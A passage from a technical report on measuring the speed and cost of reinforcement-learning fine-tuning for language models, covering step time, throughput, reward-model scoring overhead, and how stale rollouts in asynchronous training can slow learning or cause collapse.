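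The limit on each update and the KL penalty both depend on the calculated probabilities. PPO also runs its value model around this point. Developers usually generate answers with separate software that is built for speed and holds its own copy of the weights, so the updated weights must be transferred to it.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar time budget for a 70-billion-parameter policy on 64 GPUs, with 30 to 45 seconds for generation, 5 to 8 for scoring and 8 to 12 for the update. These are rough planning ranges, and actual runs differ a lot, mainly because answer lengths vary. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports times for two models trained with rule-checked rewards. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, generation took 37% of the time for the 8-billion-parameter model, updates took 22%, and preparing to generate, which includes weight transfer, took 15%.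 For the 30-billion-parameter model, the shares were 23%, 41% and 5%. Later in training, when answers had grown longer, generation took 81% of a typical step for the smaller model and 87% for the larger.

### Step time, tokens, samples and utilisation

Step time, the simplest measure, is how long one full iteration takes, but developers don't all include the same stages. NVIDIA's *Performance*, a page of benchmark results for its NeMo RL training software, defines step time as including generation, computing policy probabilities, training and "refit" (weight transfer), but doesn't mention scoring.

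Throughput in tokens per second per GPU is

$$\frac{\text{tokens processed}}{\text{seconds}\times\text{number of GPUs}}$$

The company counted only the 120,000 tokens in its answers and divided by the time for the whole step, which gives a throughput of 167. If each prompt has 200 tokens, counting the prompt once per answer raises the total to 200,000 tokens and the throughput to 278. Dividing by the 64 seconds of generation alone gives 234 without prompts and 391 with them, for the same step. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) counts both input and output tokens. NVIDIA's formula applies to a single stage, but the throughput figures in its tables are consistent with the total step time.

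Samples per second is the number of finished answers divided by the time in seconds, which is 4.4 for the company. *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure. It doesn't require deciding which tokens to count, but a policy that starts writing shorter answers will appear to train faster.

Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) compares the arithmetic a model needs with the most the hardware could do in the same time:

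$$\text{MFU} = \frac{\text{operations the model needs}}{\text{seconds}\times\text{number of GPUs}\times\text{peak operations per second per GPU}}$$

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. If the company's assistant has 8 billion parameters, an update on 200,000 tokens needs about $9.6\times10^{15}$ operations. Eight GPUs that can each do 312 trillion operations per second could do $3\times10^{16}$ in the 12 seconds the update takes, so the MFU is 32%. Over the full 90 seconds, the update uses only 4% of the operations the GPUs could do.

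A run can therefore be slow even when the update has a high MFU. *SHE* (2025) reports an MFU of 35% "during the training phase", but its step-by-step reward model raised the total training cost to about 1.5 times that of standard methods. NVIDIA's page defines training MFU as operations per second per GPU, a rate that readers have to divide by the GPU's peak to get a percentage.

### Combining the speeds of two stages

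When generation and training take turns on the same GPUs, their times add up. Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025), in *PipelineRL*, write the overall throughput as

$$r = \frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{r_{\text{gen}}} + \dfrac{1}{r_{\text{train}}}}$$

where $r_{\text{gen}}$ and $r_{\text{train}}$ are the throughputs of the two stages on their own. In their worked case, 128 H100 GPUs can generate 18.3 tokens or train on 26.02 tokens per unit of time. Taking turns, they get only 10.7 tokens through both stages, which is less than either rate.

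The formula also shows why speeding up one stage has a limited benefit. If the company doubled its generation speed, the step would take 58 seconds, making it 1.55 times as fast. Even if generation were instant, the other work would still take 26 seconds. Wang, Yang and their co-workers saw the same effect with their system, RLHFSpec. In training on chat prompts, its generation was on average 2.10 times as fast as that of Verl, a widely used open training framework, but whole training iterations were only 1.47 times as fast.

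PipelineRL runs the two stages at the same time on separate GPUs, so the slower stage sets the pace:

$$r = \min(r_{\text{gen}},\, r_{\text{train}})$$

In the worked example, 44 GPUs generate 16.9 tokens per unit of time and the other 84 can train on 17.08, so the overall rate is 16.9. This is 1.57 times the rate when generation and training alternate.

Dividing the GPUs between generation and training raises the overall rate because it keeps the generation GPUs busier. Each of the 44 works on 192 answers at once and starts a new one whenever one finishes, whereas in the alternating system each GPU has fewer and fewer answers to work on as the stage goes on. If each GPU worked only as fast as before, the best split would put about 75 GPUs on generation and 53 on training, and the overall rate would still be 10.7.

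This case is a calculation that assumes answers of every length up to the limit are equally common. In an experiment on maths problems with rule-checked rewards, Piché and colleagues found that PipelineRL reached the same reward about twice as fast as the alternating method, which they attributed to roughly doubled throughput. However, part of the comparison is an estimate, because they timed the alternating method on 32 GPUs and adjusted the result to 128. PipelineRL also trains on answers generated with slightly older weights, which can reduce how much the policy learns from each answer.

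### A few long answers hold up the batch

Generation is slow because a language model writes one token at a time, and the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory for each one. The update can process all the tokens of a finished answer together. Reading the weights takes about as long for one answer as for many, so a GPU generates efficiently only while many answers are in progress.

In *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured generation speed for Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems, using eight A40 GPUs. With each copy of the model spread over two GPUs, adding one token to each of 128 answers took 24.41 milliseconds, and adding one token to a single answer took 15.37 milliseconds. The GPUs together therefore produced about 5,200 tokens per second with 128 answers in progress and 65 with one.

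An update can't start until every answer in its batch is finished, so long answers can seriously delay training. In these experiments, 2.18% of answers exceeded 16,000 tokens. If lengths are independent, 94% of batches of 128 contain at least one such answer. With a 16,000-token limit, each GPU averaged 13.71 trillion floating-point operations per second (TFLOPS) while most answers were still in progress, but only 0.11 near the end of generation.

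Across the length limits tested, generation took between 64% and 82% of an iteration, and for between 46% and 82% of generation time, only one answer was still being generated. At the top of both ranges, eight GPUs spend about two-thirds of the iteration on one answer.

One remedy is to spread each copy of the model over more GPUs once few answers remain unfinished. Going from two GPUs to eight cut the time per token from 15.37 to 9.64 milliseconds for a single answer, but raised it from 24.41 to 30.87 milliseconds for a batch of 128, so the timing of the switch matters. Zhao and colleagues built a system that predicts when to switch. It shortened generation by up to 34.6% and the whole iteration by up to 27.2%.

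Another remedy is to postpone the long answers. *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) starts 25% more prompts than it needs, trains on the ones that finish first and saves the rest for occasional steps of long answers. Together with other improvements, this made training 2.03 to 2.56 times as fast as with Verl. Postponing changes only the order in which the policy sees the prompts, and validation scores were nearly identical.

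Generation takes up a larger share of training time when answers are allowed to be longer. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that generation took over 95% of the time once the limit reached 32,000 tokens. Chat answers vary less in length. In the million chatbot conversations that Wang, Yang and their co-workers analysed, the median answer was 378 tokens and the 95th percentile was 1,373. Generation still took more than 68.4% of an iteration in their tests, but figures from maths training probably overstate how much a chat developer could gain by dealing with the longest answers.

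### What more GPUs buy

NVIDIA's tables show how step time depends on the number of GPUs and on whether the stages alternate or overlap. When a run is "one step behind", the policy trains on answers from the previous version of its weights while the generation software generates the next batch. The next table adds GPU-seconds, the number of GPUs multiplied by the step time. DeepSeek V3 generated 512 answers per step and Qwen3-30B generated 2,048.

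| Model | GPUs | Timing | Step time (s) | GPU-seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 256 H100 | Alternating | 134 | 34,304 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 512 H100 | Alternating | 111 | 56,832 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 512 H100 | One step behind | 64.1 | 32,819 |
| Qwen3-30B | 32 H100 | Alternating | 192 | 6,144 |
| Qwen3-30B | 32 H100 | One step behind | 152 | 4,864 |
| Qwen3-30B | 192 H100 | Eight steps behind | 34.5 | 6,624 |
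| Qwen3-30B | 16 GB200 | Alternating | 221 | 3,536 |
| Qwen3-30B | 16 GB200 | One step behind | 301 | 4,816 |

Doubling the GPUs for DeepSeek V3 from 256 to 512 cut the step time by only 17%, so each step used 66% more GPU time. At $3 per GPU-hour, the cost of a step rises from $29 to $47. Each copy of the model that generates answers spans 32 GPUs, so the doubling raised the number of copies from 8 to 16 and lowered the number of answers per copy from 64 to 32. This helps explain the small speedup, because generating the next token takes almost as long for 32 answers as for 64.

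Running one step behind on the 512 GPUs brought the step time down to 64.1 seconds and the price to $27. A developer could correctly report this as 1.7 times as fast as alternating on the same GPUs or 2.1 times as fast as the 256-GPU run, but the second figure partly reflects having twice the hardware.

Overlapping the stages doesn't always help. Qwen3-30B trained faster one step behind on 32 H100s, but on 16 of the newer GB200s it took 36% longer than with alternating stages. NVIDIA doesn't explain why, but the GPUs may have been badly divided between generation and training, which would leave one group idle until the other finished. The 34.5-second run used six times as many H100s as the 192-second run and slightly more GPU time per step.

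All of these runs trained on maths problems, and none has a listed stage for reward-model scoring, so a developer using a learned reward has to add the time that scoring takes.

### How comparisons mislead

A change in answer length can look like a change in speed. Suppose the company's reward model, like those of Singhal's team, scores long answers higher, and the assistant's average answer grows from 300 to 450 tokens. If a step now takes 120 seconds, throughput rises from 167 to 188 tokens per second per GPU, but the number of answers the company trains on per second falls from 4.4 to 3.3.

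A run can also process more samples per second because the policy has learned to earn its reward with shorter outputs. When Liu and colleagues rewarded a policy only for correct labels, its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50.

NVIDIA warns that throughput figures from different versions of the software aren't comparable, because a new starting checkpoint for DeepSeek V3 wrote shorter answers. For a fair comparison, the company reports results for two versions using the newer checkpoint on 128 GPUs. Throughput rose 16%, from 26.1 tokens per second per GPU with version 0.5 to 30.2 with version 0.6.

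Counting prompt tokens matters most when answers are short. NVIDIA doesn't specify which tokens it counts, but most of its throughput figures make sense only if it counts roughly 100 to 120 tokens beyond each answer, probably the prompt. Including them raises reported throughput by 16% for DeepSeek V3 on 256 GPUs, with answers of about 700 tokens, but by only 3% for Qwen3-30B on 32 H100s, with answers of about 3,200 tokens.

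The task can affect measured training speed more than the software does. Liu and colleagues compared Verl with TRL, using a 7-billion-parameter model that handles text and images. Verl processed 2.5 times as many tokens per second on one of their content-moderation tasks (4,600 per GPU against 1,854) and about twice as many on school maths problems (1,500 against 730). Verl's own measured speed was about three times as high on the moderation task as on maths. Longer prompts would explain much of the difference between tasks, since a model can read all of a prompt's tokens at once but must write an answer's tokens one by one.

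Averages can hide slow steps and gradual changes. NVIDIA averages its throughput and step times over five steps, so, as it notes, the results don't exactly match its formula. The difference is small in NVIDIA's results, but it grows when steps vary more. If one GPU processes 100,000 tokens in 50 seconds and the next 100,000 in 150 seconds, the average of the two rates is 1,333 tokens per second, but the rate over the whole period is 1,000. A five-step average also can't show how a run slows down as the model's answers get longer.

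A new system's speedup looks larger when the baseline is slow. Wang, Yang and their co-workers found RLHFSpec up to 3.01 times as fast as OpenRLHF, another open framework, over the entire training process. It was on average 1.47 times as fast as Verl, on which they had built it, on chat prompts and 1.42 times as fast on school maths. OpenRLHF couldn't move idle models out of GPU memory, so they had to run its updates in very small batches to avoid running out. The 3.01 figure is therefore partly due to OpenRLHF's memory limitations. A developer who already uses Verl should expect a speedup closer to 1.4 or 1.5 times.

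Even careful timings may not be reproducible. In *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?*, Pulipaka, Katta and Peddireddy (2026) started each program several times and averaged the results, because separate launches on the same machine can differ enough to reverse a comparison. One reward model took 1,351 milliseconds per answer over three launches on an ordinary processor, but 468 milliseconds when they later ran the same code on the same machine. They left the original figure in the table with a warning that they no longer trust it.

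### What the reward model adds

Scoring with a fixed test can take almost no time. The reward calculations in *CantoneseLLM v2* took about 11 seconds over 150 steps. Tests that run programs take longer. In the RollPacker measurements with a 14-billion-parameter policy, scoring took 5% of step time for maths and 13% for code.

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) measures how much time a learned reward adds to training by changing only the reward in otherwise similar runs. On eight A800 GPUs, a step took 121.6 seconds with random rewards, 131.6 seconds (8.3% more) with a reward model, and 128.9 seconds (6.1% more) with a generative reward model.

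Other measurements are similar. In the RollPacker tests, a 7-billion-parameter judge took 7% of step time. *HiPRAG* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter policy to search for information. Computing its reward required extra generation and calls to an outside judge, and took 13% of step time.

A much larger reward model would change these shares, because scoring time grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. If the company's 6 seconds are for a reward model with 8 billion parameters, one with 70 billion would take about 52 seconds on the same GPUs, and the step would grow from 90 seconds to 136. Athene-RM-70B's 7-point lead over its 8-billion-parameter version in the PPE votes was within the margin of error, so the company might well prefer the faster run.

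A reward model that writes out its reasoning is slow for a different reason. It has to generate text one token at a time. If it writes 200 tokens about each of the company's 400 answers at the same speed as the policy, the resulting 80,000 tokens take 43 seconds. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, finds that generative reward models can be about five times slower than ordinary ones in relatively controlled comparisons. It adds that the number of calls matters as much as the time per call. Scoring eight answers one at a time takes 8 calls, but comparing every pair takes 28.

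How developers turn judgements into rewards also affects training time. In *RRC* (2026), a run with a generative reward model took 10.5 hours. A method that ranked the answers to each prompt took 13.2 hours, and the trained policy's score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.8% to 38.7%. Reporting only the hours would leave out this improvement, which may have justified the extra time.

Developers can avoid much of the delay from scoring by scoring each answer as soon as it is finished, while the policy is still writing others. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) measured the benefit while using reinforcement learning to train reward models that write critiques. For the 7-billion-parameter model, scoring the critiques after generation raised the step time from 156 to 289 seconds, but scoring them during generation raised it to only 196. For the 32-billion-parameter model,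 the step time rose from 655 to 874 seconds with scoring after generation and to 766 with scoring during generation. *OPPO* (2025) sends an answer to the reward model in pieces while the policy is still writing it.

Overlapping can also make training look more efficient than it is. Some systems reserve GPUs for the judge, often about a quarter of the total. Gao, Zhao and colleagues found that a GPU reserved for their 7-billion-parameter judge was only about 22.6% utilised. If the company reserved two of its eight GPUs for the judge, it should still divide its throughput by eight to get the throughput per GPU.

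Scoring speed matters more as generation gets faster. For a 7-billion-parameter policy trained on a mix of maths, code and judged questions, postponing the long answers made RollPacker 1.30 times as fast as Verl. Scheduling the scoring better then raised this to 2.01 times, a larger gain than postponing the long answers gave.

Padding can also slow scoring. To score answers in batches, programs usually pad the shorter ones to a common length. On a laptop GPU, Pulipaka and colleagues found that this cut throughput to between a quarter and a third of what they got by scoring answers one at a time. When they grouped answers of similar length, throughput was higher than with one-at-a-time scoring. They tested two small reward models, so the size of the effect may differ on large servers. If padding made the company's scoring step four times slower, it would take 108 seconds.

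### What a speed report should state

*EnGRICH* (2026) counts synchronising the generation software as generation time, running the auxiliary models as reward time, and any leftover overhead as part of the update. Each stage's average covers all updates, including those in which the stage didn't run, so the averages add up to the full time per update.

Compute used by failed runs should be reported separately, because the throughput of successful runs does not reflect it. CantoneseLLM v2's main stage of reinforcement learning used 1,697 GPU-hours, or 2,472 including failed attempts, so almost a third of the compute went into runs that produced nothing usable.

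The company could report its own run like this, with a few more invented details:

| What to state | The company's entry |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 8 GPUs, each with a peak of 312 TFLOPS, none reserved for scoring |
| Models | Policy and reward model with 8 billion parameters each |
| Work per step | 100 prompts of 200 tokens, with 4 answers to each |
| Answer length | Average 300 tokens, longest 1,200, no trend during the run |
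| Timing of stages | Alternating, so every answer comes from the current weights |
| Step time | Median 90 seconds over all 120 steps, slowest 131 |
| Stages | Generation 64 s, scoring 6 s, probabilities 6 s, update 12 s, weight transfer 2 s |
| Throughput | 167 answer tokens per second per GPU over the whole step |
| Total computing | 24 GPU-hours for the final run, 120 for five failed ones, 6 for the reward model |

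To show that a new framework is faster, the company would have to run both frameworks from the same checkpoint with the same prompts, length limit and reward model, after tuning each with similar effort. It should also repeat each run a few times and report the spread.

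## When does faster training produce a worse model?

Even if the company times two frameworks accurately, it could choose the one that trains a worse assistant. Many of the fastest systems save time by training the policy on answers from an older version of itself. In the experiments described here, using answers from a policy one update old did no measurable harm. Longer delays slowed learning, and when combined with a high learning rate, they ruined models that had seemed to be improving quickly.

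### Training on old answers

PipelineRL and the "one step behind" runs in NVIDIA's tables are examples of asynchronous training, in which generation and updates overlap. The generation GPUs can't use an update that isn't finished, so they work with older weights. A run starts like this:

| Period | Generation GPUs | Training GPUs | Staleness of the training batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write batch A with weights 0 | Idle | – |
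| 2 | Write batch B with weights 0 | Train on A, producing weights 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Write batch C with weights 1 | Train on B, producing weights 2 | 1 |

In period 3, the training GPUs start from weights 1 but train on answers generated with weights 0. Batch B therefore has a staleness of 1, and so does every later batch. Staleness is higher if generation runs further ahead or receives new weights less often. Developers accept higher staleness partly for convenience. Lambert notes that sending weights less often makes it easier to spread a run over several data centres.

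Alternating systems can also train on somewhat stale data. If a developer generates one large batch and splits it into 16 parts, updating the policy after each part, the last part is 15 updates old when the policy trains on it.

Staleness matters because the training algorithm treats the batch as a sample of what the policy writes now. The usual correction is importance weighting, which multiplies each answer's contribution to the update by

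$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{current}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}$$

If the old weights gave answers A and B a 50% chance each, and the current weights give A 80%, a stale batch of ten still contains about five of each. The ratio of current to old probability is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for A and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for B. Weighted by this ratio, the five As count as eight and the five Bs as two, which matches the mixture the current policy would produce.

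This is right on average but can be very noisy, because the ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each of 300 tokens has become just 1% more probable, the answer's ratio is about 20. With stale rollouts, a few answers like this can dominate an update, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues found in *Stable Asynchrony* (2026). They track the problem with the effective sample size, for which the standard formula is

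$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \rho_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \rho_i^2}$$

If nine answers have a ratio of 1 and the tenth has a ratio of 20, the effective sample size is $29^2/409$, or about 2, so the update is about as noisy as one based on two answers. Whenever the effective sample size falls, Huang and colleagues reduce the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. They report stable training on maths and general reasoning problems with rollouts up to 128 steps old.

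PPO and GRPO avoid extreme products because they limit each token's ratio separately. But the policy then learns less from old answers. With an upper limit of 1.28, for example, a token in a good answer contributes nothing to the update if its ratio has reached 1.6. GRPO also has to compare all the answers to a prompt with one another, so the early ones grow stale while the last one is still being written, as *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

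### Summaries and a chatbot trained against reward models

The most direct evidence on learned rewards comes from Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*. They first trained a 410-million-parameter policy to summarize Reddit posts. As in Gao's experiments, a larger gold model labelled the preference data and judged the results. To vary staleness, they had the policy write N batches at once and then made N updates, one on each batch. With N = 1 no batch is stale, and with N = 64 the last batch is 63 updates old when it is used.

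PPO's win rate against human-written summaries was highest at N = 1, nearly as high at N = 2, and fell as N increased further. However, win rate plotted against KL divergence followed roughly the same curve for every N. Staleness slowed the policy's progress along that curve but didn't lower its win rate at a given KL. Stale PPO runs in this experiment were therefore worse mainly because they had learned less in the same number of updates.

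The damage depended on the algorithm. PPO did best without staleness but lost much of its advantage as staleness grew, as did RLOO. Online DPO held up best and was the only method that still learned reasonably well at N = 64. In this method, the policy generates two answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the better one, and the policy trains on the pair with DPO's loss. Imitating the better of two answers did not have the same benefit, so the team suspects that the benefit comes from the comparison inside DPO's loss.

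Larger policies were also less harmed by training on old answers. At 2.8 billion parameters, even the N = 64 run ended close to the best result. Making the reward model larger reduced overoptimization but did not make training more tolerant of old answers.

Noukhovitch and colleagues then built a real asynchronous system with a staleness of 1. On summaries, it matched the final win rate and KL of synchronous (alternating) training at all three policy sizes, and the largest policy trained 25% faster. Part of that speedup came from software, because the synchronous runs generated text with a training library while the asynchronous runs used vLLM, a specialised generation program. In the team's test with a 7-billion-parameter model, vLLM was 12 times as fast as the training library.

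The chatbot experiment was a fairer comparison because both versions used vLLM. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 human-written examples, fitted a reward model to preferences from GPT-4o, and trained the policy with online DPO on eight H100s. One GPU generated answers and the other seven did the training.

| | Before training | Synchronous | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against human answers | 31.8% | 57.2% | 57.2% |
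| Average length (tokens) | 198 | 286 | 291 |
| Training time, relative to synchronous | – | 100% | 62% |

Reward and KL were also generally the same. This is good evidence that a chatbot can train one step behind without losing quality, but GPT-4o both supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so the test could have missed a loss that GPT-4o doesn't detect. The 38% time saving is relative to a synchronous run in which seven GPUs sat idle while one generated, and that one sat idle while the other seven trained. The team says well-optimized synchronous libraries would probably outperform its own set-up.

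A third experiment used rule-checked rewards on school maths problems. Asynchronous training took 129 minutes, compared with 218 for synchronous training, and accuracy was 52.6% compared with 52.2%. The paper reports this run as 68% faster and the chatbot run as 38% faster, but the 68% is an increase in speed and the 38% is a reduction in time. Measured as time saved, the figures are 41% and 38%.

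The team also found two ways to train faster, but both moved the policy further from its starting point (a higher KL) for the same win rate. A developer who measured only win rate and time would miss this. When training was the bottleneck, they used the idle generation GPU to write four summaries per prompt instead of two, then trained on only the best and the worst. The gap in reward between the two roughly doubled, and the policy reached the same win rate in half as many steps, 2.5 times as fast as synchronous training. When generation was the bottleneck, they made two or three updates on each batch, which raised the win rate of the two smaller policies for the same number of summaries.

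### How long before a fast run collapses?

Later experiments, mostly with rule-checked rewards, tested much greater staleness. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on maths problems. The generation GPUs received new weights only once every $S$ updates, so staleness rose from 0 to $S-1$ before returning to 0. They used plain GRPO with no extra correction for staleness, and counted a run as collapsed when its average reward dropped abruptly and severely.

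This table shows the update at which each run collapsed, for different learning rates. The results were identical for both model sizes.

| Weights sent every | $10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $2\times10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 updates | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 updates | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 updates | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on $S$ multiplied by the learning rate $\eta$. Every run with $S\eta$ at or below $1.6\times10^{-6}$ was stable, and every run at or above $3.2\times10^{-6}$ collapsed. The product matters because staleness is measured in updates, and the learning rate affects how far each update moves the policy. Eight updates can leave the old and current policies as far apart as 16 updates half the size.

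Doubling $S$ therefore halves the highest safe learning rate. If the policy needs more updates to learn as much at the lower rate, the run saves time only when the extra throughput more than offsets the additional updates.

Among the runs that collapsed, the timing depended only on the learning rate $\eta$, not on $S$. They collapsed when the number of updates multiplied by $\eta$ reached about $3.2\times10^{-5}$. Lowering the learning rate can therefore postpone a collapse without preventing it. At $S = 32$, cutting the rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ moved the collapse from update 32 to update 320, so a test of 300 updates would have missed it. At $8\times10^{-8}$, the 3-billion-parameter model was still stable after about 1,400 updates.

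Song and colleagues explain the pattern with a feedback loop. An update based on old answers can push the policy further in the direction it has just moved. If this push is strong enough and keeps the same direction after new weights arrive, the policy drifts until the old answers are no longer useful for guiding updates. Their upper bound on the error from staleness grows with $S\eta$, but they assume the feedback and do not prove that it occurs in every run.

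The team repeated the test on Qwen3-8B with $S = 16$ and a different set of maths problems. At the three higher learning rates, reward rose quickly, then dropped abruptly at updates 64, 128 and 320. Accuracy on separate tests fell too. At the lowest rate, $10^{-7}$, the model learned more slowly but stayed stable for about 800 updates and reached a test accuracy of about 67%. A developer who compared the four runs after 50 updates would probably have chosen one that later collapsed.

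The team also checked the gradients for a warning sign, since the policy may be drifting when successive gradients point the same way. Close to the stability boundary, however, this alignment stayed as low as in a stable run and rose only around the time of the collapse, so low alignment is not enough to call a run safe.

The exact numbers are specific to these set-ups. Qwen collapsed at twice the Llama value of updates times learning rate. Most settings had only one run, although three repeats of the 3-billion-parameter model at $S = 32$ gave the same collapse times. Collapses were detectable only when new weights reached the generation GPUs, so the times are accurate to within $S$ updates. Other developers can still use the method, which is to try several combinations of $S$ and learning rate and then test the chosen one for as long as the real run will last.

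### Finished answers waiting in a queue

Some staleness does not make training faster. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) separates the staleness an answer gathers while the policy is generating it from the staleness it gathers while waiting for training. Suppose a policy generates the first half of an answer with version 10 of the weights and the second half with version 12, and the training GPUs use the answer at version 15. When the answer was finished, the first half was two versions old and the second half was zero versions old, for an average of 1. Waiting added another 3, for a total of 4.

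If the generation GPUs produce answers faster than the training GPUs can use them, finished answers pile up in a queue. Each model update makes every waiting answer one version older, and the extra answers don't speed up training because the training GPUs are already busy. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with rule-checked rewards, the staleness caused by waiting grew with the queue, while the rest stayed fairly steady. In runs with a limit on staleness, looser limits slowed early learning, and a limit of 8 slowed it most.

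The PACE system discards surplus answers. If 150 answers are waiting and the target is 100, it aims to reject a third of them, starting with the stalest. Long answers are often stale because they took a long time to write, and hard problems tend to need long answers, so rejecting by age alone could leave the policy with too many easy problems. PACE therefore gives writing time less weight if the updated policy still assigns about the same probability to the beginning of the answer as before.

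| Training method | Maths, 8B model | Maths with code tools, 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| Asynchronous, no filtering | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| Asynchronous with PACE | 41.3% | 47.9% |

After up to 300 training steps, unfiltered asynchronous training lowered average accuracy on six competition tests by almost 5 points for ordinary maths and by 16 points when the model could run code. BrUMO 2025 alone accounted for about two-fifths of the smaller loss. For each method, the team reported the checkpoint with the best average on the same six tests, which inflates all the results somewhat and makes the 0.2-point difference between PACE and synchronous training meaningless.

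In a separate timing test on six GPUs, a step took 97 seconds with synchronous training, 26 without synchronization or filtering, and 28 with PACE. The unfiltered system was therefore 3.7 times as fast per step as synchronous training, but step time doesn't show the accuracy it lost. Step time also overstates how much PACE saves. Its steps were 71% shorter than synchronous steps, but it reportedly needed 47% less GPU time to match the synchronous model's performance. The two savings aren't strictly comparable because the accuracy runs used 16 GPUs.

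### The case that a little staleness is harmless

Other papers report large speedups with no visible loss of quality. In *Laminar* (Sheng, Tong and colleagues, 2025), each group of generation GPUs collects new weights whenever it is ready. The system also gathers the last unfinished answers onto a few GPUs so that the others can move on to newer weights. On maths problems with rule-checked rewards, training reward rose 1.77 times as fast in wall-clock time as with synchronous Verl for a 7-billion-parameter model, and 1.59 times as fast for a 32-billion-parameter model.

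Staleness in these runs never exceeded 4, but Laminar measures it in iterations, each of which contains 16 updates in its general settings. Four iterations could therefore mean 64 updates, well above the values of $S$ that led to collapse in the Llama runs. The two results are compatible because a low enough learning rate or different training settings could keep such a run stable.

Laminar's results are also less favourable to asynchronous training in general than its own speedup suggests. Verl, which is synchronous, was the best of the other systems compared. The rest were asynchronous and had higher throughput than Verl, but according to Sheng and colleagues, staleness or other errors outweighed the gain. One such error comes from switching weights partway through an answer, so that different versions of the policy generate different parts of it.

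CadenceRL, a system for generating answers on a mixture of GPU types, offers weaker evidence. In *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) compared it with synchronous training and four other asynchronous methods on Qwen3-8B, with a staleness of 1 and automatically checked rewards. The reward curves for all six overlapped, but they cover only 30 updates, one per iteration, and in Song's Qwen runs even the highest learning rate didn't cause a collapse until update 64. The team also varied the staleness setting from 1 to 5 on a larger model but reported only speed, which rose up to a setting of 3 and then declined.

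A better algorithm may make old answers much less of a problem. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a method designed for old answers matched or beat GRPO on competition maths and coding, and learned more from each answer. Generation and training can also overlap without any staleness, as in *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025). In principle, the training GPUs can calculate each finished answer's contribution to the update while the policy is still writing the others, and change the weights only after every answer is finished. The longest answer can still delay the update.

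### Two programs that disagree about the same weights

A run can be slightly off-policy even with a staleness of zero. The generation and training programs add the same numbers in different orders and round them at different points, so they can give the same token different probabilities. The policy that generated the answer then differs slightly from the policy being trained, although their weights are identical.

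Suppose the two probabilities for each token differ by a random error of about 1%. These errors partly cancel over a whole answer. The answer's two probabilities typically differ by a factor of about 1.2 for a 300-token chat answer and 3.5 for 16,000 tokens of mathematical reasoning.

Yao, Liu and colleagues drew attention to this in *Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training* (2025). They proposed another importance weight, the training program's probability divided by the generation program's, capped so that no token counts too much. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the mismatch to the number format. Most developers use BF16, which stores 8 significant binary digits. FP16 stores 11, so its rounding errors are about an eighth as large, and the paper reports that switching to it made training more stable.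 But FP16 covers a much smaller range of values, so developers have to scale some numbers to fit.

The importance ratio can hide this mismatch or correct for it, depending on how a developer calculates the ratio. In the company's run, the training software recalculates the old probabilities after generation, so both halves of the ratio come from the same program and the mismatch doesn't show up in it. The PACE experiments instead used the probabilities that the generation program recorded as it wrote each answer, so their ratio reflects both staleness and the mismatch between programs.

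Noukhovitch's summarization runs suggest that the effect can be small for short answers. The synchronous version used one library for both generation and training. The asynchronous version used a separate library for each and trained on answers from a model one step old, yet the results matched.

### Do these results apply to learned rewards?

The basic problem is the same for any reward, because the gap between the old and current policies depends only on their probabilities. Combining high staleness with a high learning rate is therefore likely to be risky when training against a reward model too. However, the thresholds from the maths experiments may not apply, because none of the collapse experiments used a learned reward.

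Several differences between chat and maths training could matter. Chat answers are shorter and vary less in length, so they become less stale while being written, but there is less time to save. A slow reward model adds to staleness if the policy keeps updating while answers wait for their scores. With GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a maths problem when every answer is wrong, because all the rewards are equal. A reward model almost always gives the answers to a prompt slightly different scores, and standard GRPO divides by their spread, which magnifies small differences. The policy may then keep changing in response to differences that are mostly noise.

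A failure could also be harder to notice with a learned reward. In the maths runs, a collapse lowered the reward because the answers were wrong, but a learned reward might not fall at all, so checking win rates on fresh prompts matters more in a fast run that uses one.

The saving is hardly worth this trouble for the company. Even if asynchronous training cut the time of its $72 run by 38%, it would save only $27, while a 300-pair comparison to check the result would cost $150. At the same prices, a laboratory spending 10,000 GPU-hours on one run would save $11,400, far more than the cost of the check.

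## How can speed and quality be compared together?

In the PACE experiments, unfiltered asynchronous steps took about a quarter as long as synchronous ones but produced a less accurate model, so a developer choosing between systems has to measure speed and quality on the same runs. The developer can fix a level of quality and measure how long each system takes to reach it (time to target), or fix a budget and compare the quality each system reaches within it. A third option is to plot quality against compute for the whole run. The curve shows both of the simpler measures, but plotting it requires measuring quality at many checkpoints.

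### Why reward per GPU-hour misleads

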